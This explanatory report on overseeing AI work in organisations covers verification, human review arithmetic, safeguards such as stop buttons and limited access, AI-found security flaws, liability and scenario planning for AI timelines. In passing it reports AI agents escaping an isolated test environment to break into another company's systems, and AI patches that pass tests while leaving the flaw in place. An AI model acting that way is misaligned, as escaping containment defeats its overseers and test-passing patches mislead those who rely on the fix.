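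Machine-checking a proof verifies only its logic. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that OpenAI published machine-checked proofs for ten open problems in August, and that two mathematicians recognised their own uncredited arguments in them. People also have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, especially when the AI itself translated the question into Lean, as in the system described in *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026).

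Some business problems are similar. Suppose an AI plans the routes of 200 delivery vans. A simple program can confirm that every parcel is on a van, that no driver exceeds the legal hours and that the vans cover less distance than before. Nobody has to understand how the AI found the plan. However, these checks don't show whether a much better plan exists.

### Hard to check as well

Suppose a company asks an AI whether to settle a lawsuit. The AI estimates a 70% chance of winning and recommends going to trial. If the company loses, the advice may still have been right, since that estimate leaves a 30% chance of losing. The company could keep a record of such estimates, but after 100 similar cases its win rate would still be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. A company with five lawsuits a year would need 20 years to accumulate that many cases.

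Parts of the advice are easy to check. A lawyer can look up every court decision the AI cites, and lawyers who don't risk being fined. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. But a memo whose citations are all correct can still recommend the wrong strategy.

Developers can check a software repair by running tests, but the tests may not show whether the flaw has been fixed. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes how two AI models from mid-2026 tried to repair six serious security flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing what the program did. They often added code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better. The researchers work for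 1Password, which sells security software.

### When a human reviewer makes the result worse

Many organisations plan to have a person approve whatever the AI proposes. This improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. For example, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's wrong answers and wrongly changes 5% of its right ones would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 89% of the time.

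| AI's right answers before review | Gained by review | Lost by review | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 points | 3.5 points | 78.5% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.5 points | 89.5% |
| 98% | 0.8 points | 4.9 points | 93.9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but review lowers accuracy once the AI gets more than about 89% of the answers right. An organisation that tested its review process on last year's model could therefore be making this year's answers worse without noticing. Review can still be worthwhile if the reviewer spoils a few answers where mistakes matter little but catches one that would have bankrupted the company.

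Experimental results are mostly consistent with this arithmetic. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone (a standardised difference of −0.23). Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. It also worked better for creating content than for making decisions. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's.

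Goh and colleagues tested the diagnostic reasoning of 50 US physicians in a trial published in 2024. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 evidently failed to use much of what it offered, although the researchers wrote the prompts when it worked alone, and a busy doctor might write worse ones.

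Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite danger, trusting the AI too much. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the physicians who received error-free advice. The study was small and its error rate unusually high, but the participants knew that AI makes mistakes and still followed many of them.

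A better division of labour can avoid both problems. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, AI sorted the scans by risk. Normally two radiologists read every scan, but in the AI group one read most scans and two read the riskiest, where a second opinion was most likely to matter. The radiologists still made the decisions. They detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings.

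### Four safeguards and their limits

Organisations can have a system's work checked independently, for example by a model from a different supplier. If two models each miss 10% of mistakes and they fail independently, both miss only 1%. But models learn from much of the same text, so they probably miss some of the same mistakes. If every model misses the same 5%, adding more models as checkers can't bring the share missed below 5%.

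Sampling takes less work than reviewing everything. A company can have its best people spend a day on each of a few randomly chosen results instead of ten minutes on every result. But if the reviewers find no mistakes in 100 results, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 results without a mistake. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against rare disasters, and it fails altogether when the reviewers can't recognise a mistake.

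A third approach is to give the AI authority in stages. An AI that pays invoices might first suggest payments, then make them with approval, then pay anything under $1,000 without approval. However, its record with small invoices is weak evidence of how it would handle a $2 million one, and that record becomes less relevant whenever the supplier replaces the model.

The fourth safeguard is the right to stop the system. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under somebody else's control. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit insiders. A bank doesn't let even a trusted trader approve his own trades, and it can limit an AI's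 access in the same way without first deciding whether the AI is trustworthy.

A stop button only works if somebody sees in time that it is needed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, which were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Carrier Management (2026), the break-in took hours, while a person would probably have needed weeks. Stopping a system can also cause damage, for instance if only half of the month's salaries have been paid. The company therefore needs a way to finish the job without the AI, and staff who remember how to do it.

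### Security: more flaws than anyone can repair

The oversight problem already exists in software security, where AI finds flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count found 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing old backlogs, and points out that more recorded flaws don't necessarily mean more risk. The flaws existed before anyone found them, and a repaired flaw no longer endangers those who install the update.

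Installing the updates is itself a problem. A year ago Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). In November it fixed another 1,093 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Companies often have to test updates before installing them, because a repair to one program can break another.

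Software that volunteers maintain is in more difficulty. Since April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given outside organisations access to its Mythos model to search for flaws, and the company also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic publishes the results of its own search:

| Flaws by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
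| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have repaired | 629 |

People have reviewed only about a sixth of what the AI found, and Anthropic calls this human step "the rate limiting step".

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account, based on the only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 have gone to maintainers but are not marked as fixed. In the eight weeks to 2 November, total findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

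KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 is higher than the figure of 217 because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whatever its status in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on such flaws, and that the ledger leaves out whatever Glasswing's partners repair in their own products. The share of reported flaws with a repair is low by either count, at about 12% using the larger figure and 4% using the smaller.

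Many reports also turn out to be wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19, rated six as minor and had not yet decided on nine. Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, so it doesn't contradict his experience. When Anthropic sends unreviewed findings, the maintainer has to sort out the false ones.

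#### Are attackers keeping up?

VulnCheck says the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which came to 1,363 flaws by mid-November. Because the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws have risen more slowly, to 324 by 27 November from 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

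The statistics site Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate the share of recorded flaws that attackers use. More organisations may now register flaws, which raises the number recorded but not the number that attackers use. The share could therefore stay flat or fall while companies face more attacks. For a company's security team, the number of exploited flaws in the software the company runs is a better guide.

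Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management quotes an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future who puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72. The two firms presumably measure different things, but both report a steep fall. Moody's found that companies typically take three months to repair flaws that attackers are exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

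Organisations can't repair every flaw at once, so they have to choose which to repair first. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to ask four questions about each flaw: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. A private company can use the same questions. By mid-October, CISA's list of exploited flaws included only 26 of the more than 4,000 that Microsoft had fixed this year, so a company could start with those 26.

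An organisation shouldn't rely on CISA's list of software flaws alone. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on health-record software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the software, and attackers began using five newly registered flaws within 24 hours. By 4 December, none of the software's flaws was on CISA's list. A clinic that waited for the official warning would have been open to attack for almost four weeks.

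### Who answers for the decision?

IBM (2026), which sells tools for controlling AI, surveyed 2,000 technology executives, and two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. In the previous year, their organisations had an average of 54 incidents with AI agents that somebody had to correct. About nine of those were serious, meaning they took more than four hours to contain.

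A company normally has to answer to customers for its AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The New York lawyers couldn't pass the blame to ChatGPT either.

Directors have more protection. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, without a conflict of interest and after informing themselves properly. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and they mustn't ignore its warnings. So courts look at whether the board had a sensible process, and they don't expect directors to be able to redo the AI's analysis.

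Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees or on carefully chosen experts. It is unclear whether an AI counts as any of these, so a board that relies on one could lack that protection. A cautious board would have a named person vouch for the AI's advice and record how that person tested it. That person may not be able to judge the advice itself, but they can judge the AI's record and the checks on it. Overruling an AI can also be risky. If an AI has clearly outperformed a hospital's doctors for years and a patient dies after the hospital overrules it, the hospital may have to explain that decision.

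Insurance may not cover the loss. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for other policies, including those that protect directors. Some other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors, so a company has to read its own policies to know whether it is covered.

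Insurers have good reason to be nervous because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If all the clients use one model and a single flaw hits them together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but paying $1 billion in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

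### Should people hand over decisions at all?

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

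The disagreement between them is real, although they all run or work for competing companies, and a reputation for keeping people in charge is good for business. If an AI makes better medical decisions than doctors, overruling it tends to harm patients, and the reviewer who lowered accuracy from 98% to 93.9% in the example above would be causing deaths. But people who have stopped making a kind of decision may not notice when the AI begins to make it badly, and may no longer be able to make it themselves.

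Many business decisions fall somewhere between the two sides of Amodei's distinction. A bank that lets an AI approve one mortgage has given it a task. But if every bank in a country uses the same AI for every mortgage, the AI largely decides who can buy a home, even though no single approval matters much.

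## Turning forecasts into an organisation's plans

An organisation has to decide now whom to hire, train and buy from, although credible forecasts of when AI will do most expert work run from 2027 to after 2050. It can't wait for forecasters to agree, because they may go on disagreeing until AI is doing that work. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AI forecasting for the research organisation RAND, recommend using forecasts the way defence planners use possible wars. They prepare for any war that is plausible and would do great damage, without agreeing on how likely it is.

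An organisation can apply this idea in six steps:

1. List the functions it depends on.
2. Give each function a range of dates by which AI might do it as well as the staff.
3. Describe a slow, a continued and a rapid future for AI, and give each a probability.
4. Separate decisions that are easy to reverse from those that aren't.
5. Fix trigger points, meaning observable events at which the organisation carries out a decision it has already prepared, and name who acts on each.
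6. Update the dates and probabilities every quarter.

An invented law firm will serve as the example throughout.

### Functions and dates

The list should contain functions, such as contract review, rather than job titles, since AI may do part of a job years before the rest.

For contract review, the firm can measure AI's progress itself. Suppose the share of AI reviews good enough to send out has risen from 40% to 60% over two quarters, and the firm needs 95%. That is a gain of about 0.41 a quarter on the log-odds scale introduced earlier for test scores, with 2.54 remaining. At this pace, the share reaches 95% in just over six quarters, around July 2028. If progress is twice as fast, it reaches 95% in autumn 2027, and if progress is half as fast, in early 2030.

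The firm has no such measurements for its other functions, so it has to rely on published forecasts or guess.

| Function (invented figures) | Early date | Middle date | Late date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 | The firm's own tests |
| Advice on settling lawsuits | 2028 | 2035 | After 2050 | Published forecasts of AGI |
| Winning and keeping clients | 2030 | 2045 | Perhaps never | Guesswork |

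For lawsuits, the early date comes from company leaders and the late one from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Sarma and colleagues treat the general shift towards earlier forecasts and the growth in computing power and investment as robust signals, but they put little trust in any specific date. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked much like both non-experts' forecasts and earlier ones that had failed.

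### Three scenarios and their probabilities

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three paths for AI that a company can adapt for its own planning. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the slow scenario, matches most people at most cognitive tasks in the continued scenario, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them in the rapid scenario. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) also describes a complete stall in progress as plausible, so the company's slow scenario should allow for one.

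The firm could start with the probabilities from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues. They gave a 47% chance of moderate progress by 2030 and a 14% chance of rapid progress, which leaves 39% for slow progress. AI experts gave almost the same combined chance of moderate or rapid progress, and superforecasters gave a slightly lower one.

These probabilities are probably out of date, because the survey ended in February 2026. Its moderate scenario included AI that completes five-day coding tasks, and the best models can now do about half of those. It also included robots that do basic housework, which are much further off. The firm might reasonably move to 20% for slow, 40% for continued and 40% for rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasters would shift further towards rapid progress.

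Some planners, including the Government Office for Science, deliberately leave out probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) also gives its scenarios no weights, because ranking dangers by likelihood tends to exclude unfamiliar ones. Britain's national security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

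That approach suits a government looking for gaps in its defences. A firm choosing between two costs can't avoid probabilities, because either option makes sense only if some futures are likely enough. But it can try several sets of probabilities and see whether the decision changes.

Scenarios can also be too alike. FEMA, the US emergency agency, used 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and this skewed its list of what the country needed. Three scenarios that differ only in how fast AI advances have a similar weakness, so the firm should add a shock to each, such as the sudden loss of its AI supplier.

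### Decisions that are hard to undo

The firm can cancel a one-year AI subscription at little cost, so it may as well choose whatever suits the most likely scenario. Rebuilding its training programme would take years, so before ending it, the firm has to consider how that decision would turn out in every scenario.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish investments that are worthwhile on any timeline from strategies that make sense only on a particular one. For the law firm, organising its files, testing AI on its own work and trying out a second supplier are useful however fast AI improves, but ending the training programme makes sense only if AI improves rapidly. Mengesha and colleagues add a kind of insurance, meaning abilities that matter mainly in severe cases but can't be replaced by anything else, such as having a few lawyers who can still work without AI.

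Different decisions also require different evidence. Sarma and colleagues advise acting on security as soon as somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if the model isn't on sale. Workforce changes can wait for visible effects, such as lost jobs or higher productivity, but retraining programmes take years to set up, so work on them has to start earlier.

### An invented case: keeping the trainees

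Suppose the law firm can either keep its trainee intake for three years, at $2 million a year, or stop it. If it stops and still needs human judgement after three years, it will have to spend $15 million rebuilding its supply of lawyers. Keeping the intake costs $6 million, while stopping has an expected cost of $15 million multiplied by the probability that the firm will still need human judgement. The two costs are equal when that probability is 40% (6 ÷ 15), so keeping the intake is cheaper if the probability is higher.

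A half-size intake costs $3 million. Suppose it also reduces the rebuilding cost to $5 million, because the firm keeps its trainers and only has to expand the programme.

| Scenario or set of probabilities | Chance that the firm still needs human judgement | Full intake | Half-size intake | No intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 90% | $6.0 million | $7.5 million | $13.5 million |
| Continued | 70% | $6.0 million | $6.5 million | $10.5 million |
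| Rapid | 10% | $6.0 million | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Economists' probabilities (39%, 47%, 14%) | 69% | $6.0 million | $6.5 million | $10.4 million |
| The firm's probabilities (20%, 40%, 40%) | 50% | $6.0 million | $5.5 million | $7.5 million |
| A believer in rapid progress (10%, 30%, 60%) | 36% | $6.0 million | $4.8 million | $5.4 million |

If the only choice were between a full intake and none, the believer in rapid progress would stop taking trainees and everyone else would continue. Adding the option of a half-size intake removes much of that disagreement. It costs the least whenever the probability is between 30% and 60%, so even the believer would still take some trainees.

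This result depends on the rebuilding cost falling to $5 million. If halving the intake only halved that cost, to $7.5 million, the half-size intake would always cost the average of the other two options, so it would never be the cheapest. Before choosing it, the firm should find out whether a small programme would keep its trainers.

The firm could also decide one year at a time. Suppose it runs a full intake for a year and can then tell whether the rapid scenario has begun. If it has (a 40% chance), the firm stops and faces a 10% risk of the $15 million cost. If not, it pays for two more years. The expected cost is 2 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 4 = $5 million, less than any option in the table at the firm's own probabilities. In practice, the evidence after a year will be less clear, so the saving will be smaller.

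The calculation also assumes that the firm could hire the lawyers for $15 million. It might not be able to if other firms had stopped training too, so a cautious firm would keep its trainees even if the probability were somewhat below 40%.

### Trigger points and who acts on them

Deciding year by year only works if the firm has settled in advance what evidence would change its mind.

| Trigger point (invented) | Who acts | Prepared decision |
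|---|---|---|
| AI gets at least 48 of 50 test contracts right in two consecutive quarters | Head of contracts | Lawyers check a sample of reviews instead of all of them |
| A rival offers standard reviews at less than half the firm's price | Managing partner | The firm switches to a low fixed price |
| The AI supplier raises its price by 50%, or gives less than 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model | Head of technology | Routine work moves to a second supplier that the firm has already tested |
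| Senior lawyers, grading blind, prefer AI's advice to their colleagues' in most of 40 closed lawsuits | Head of training | The partners meet within a month to decide on next year's intake |

The contract test is repeated over two quarters because an AI could pass once by luck. An AI that gets 90% of contracts right would pass in a single quarter about 11% of the time, but in two consecutive quarters only about 1% of the time.

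Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers but warn against letting them set off a response automatically. AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without governments changing much, partly because people disagree about what a threshold means once AI reaches it. For example, Sarma and colleagues wrote in April that plans based on slow progress would need revision once AI could complete software projects of several weeks by itself. In June, METR reported that AI agents were completing projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. Readers would disagree about whether such easily checked projects meet the threshold.

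Mengesha and colleagues see the same problem but still value commitments of the form "if this happens, we do that", because these settle who acts without anyone having to predict when the event will happen. The law firm can get most of this benefit by using precise numbers from its own work as triggers. Those triggers can start small, reversible changes automatically, while for a decision such as ending the intake, the trigger only sets a deadline for a meeting.

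Someone also has to be responsible for watching for the trigger. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk rating in its safety framework. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had dismantled the team that judges whether models reach such thresholds. Other staff may have taken over the work. But a company that reorganises can easily lose track of who was supposed to act, so each trigger needs a deputy as well as an owner.

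### Updating every quarter

Sarma and colleagues think yearly reviews would be too slow if AI develops as fast as in the shortest forecasts. In the spring, AI came close to the expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 before the panel had finished answering.

The firm can update its probabilities by asking how likely the latest evidence was in each scenario. Suppose AI's score on the firm's contracts jumps by an amount that had a 10% chance in the slow scenario, 30% in the continued one and 60% in the rapid one. Multiplying each chance by the scenario's old probability gives 0.02, 0.12 and 0.24. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives new probabilities of 5%, 32% and 63%. The chance that the firm will still need human judgement falls from 50% to 33%. The half-size intake is still the cheapest option, but after another result like this, stopping the intake would be cheaper.

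The firm should also write down its forecasts and score them later to see in which direction it tends to err. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the previous year's survey. They beat most others at forecasting cybersecurity scores, but did worst on benchmarks where progress was slower than they had expected.

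### What governments have done

Companies that merely use AI rarely publish plans of this kind, so most documented examples come from governments.

Britain's scenarios are the most detailed. The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023 by choosing five major uncertainties and taking two extremes of each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The 2026 version has six uncertainties, including job losses, and again five scenarios. In the most extreme, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and recruitment of beginners has collapsed in many sectors. The office advises officials to test every policy against all five scenarios, and to work backwards from the future they want to the steps needed to reach it. Departments across the government have used the 2023 set, but that doesn't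 show whether their policies improved.

The United States has put such planning into law. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials by 1 April 2026. It must meet at least quarterly, prepare a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists (including AGI), and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

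On paper, the plan for the committee has much of what it needs, including named people, a deadline and regular meetings. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the law provides no staff or budget, and that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. By 30 June there was no public sign that the committee existed, although the Pentagon didn't have to announce it. Basumallik et al. fear that busy officials will delegate the work and the committee will become a formality. A company board that sets up an AI committee runs the same risk.

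Other organisations have rehearsed possible scenarios. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start work on the most difficult scenarios immediately. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games about economic and social crises caused by AGI, with players from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. Such games show what informed people worry about, but those worries aren't evidence of what will happen. For a company, the main use of a game is to find out who would lack the authority or information to act, and an afternoon could be enough for that.

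### Common mistakes

Many plans assume one future. Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, so they helped little against COVID-19. A law firm that plans only for July 2028 could be just as unprepared if a rival starts selling AI reviews in autumn 2027.

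Trusting public benchmarks more than one's own tests is also a mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and how the contributing mathematicians learned this only when the company announced a result. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Even a fair ranking doesn't show how well a product will review the law firm's contracts, so the firm should rely on its own blind tests, using contracts that the supplier has never seen.

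Some companies will be tempted to cut staff before AI can do their work. If the law firm dismisses its reviewers in January 2027, expecting AI to be good enough in mid-2028, it will have nobody who can review contracts properly for 18 months, or for three years if the late date turns out to be right. Waiting for its own test results would cost it at most a few extra months of salaries.

But waiting for certainty is also a choice, because every year without an intake leaves a firm with fewer senior lawyers later, whether or not the partners intended it. The preparations that take longest therefore have to start while the evidence is still poor.

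### Is elaborate planning worth it?

There is a good case for doing much less. The probabilities are guesses, and putting them in a spreadsheet can make them look more certain than they are. If forecasts for a function range from 2030 to never, the firm might do just as well with general flexibility, such as cash reserves, short contracts, a second supplier and staff who can change roles. Sarma and colleagues also warn that money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems, and that the fear of being unprepared can justify almost any expense.

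Mengesha and colleagues offer some support for the simpler approach. They used several decision rules to rank the abilities a government would need in an AI crisis, and most of the rules gave nearly the same order. General abilities, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top. If that result held more widely, planners could often act without settling the probabilities. But the study was a pilot that rated only 13 of 65 abilities, and a rule that counted only decisive measures gave a very different order.

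Flexibility also doesn't tell the law firm how many trainees to hire next year. A sensible compromise is to rely on flexibility for most functions and keep the calculations for the few decisions that are expensive and hard to reverse. In the invented example, deciding year by year saved $500,000 compared with the best fixed plan, so the firm shouldn't spend more than that on planning its intake. A firm with ten employees could probably manage with a one-page plan and an afternoon of planning each quarter.
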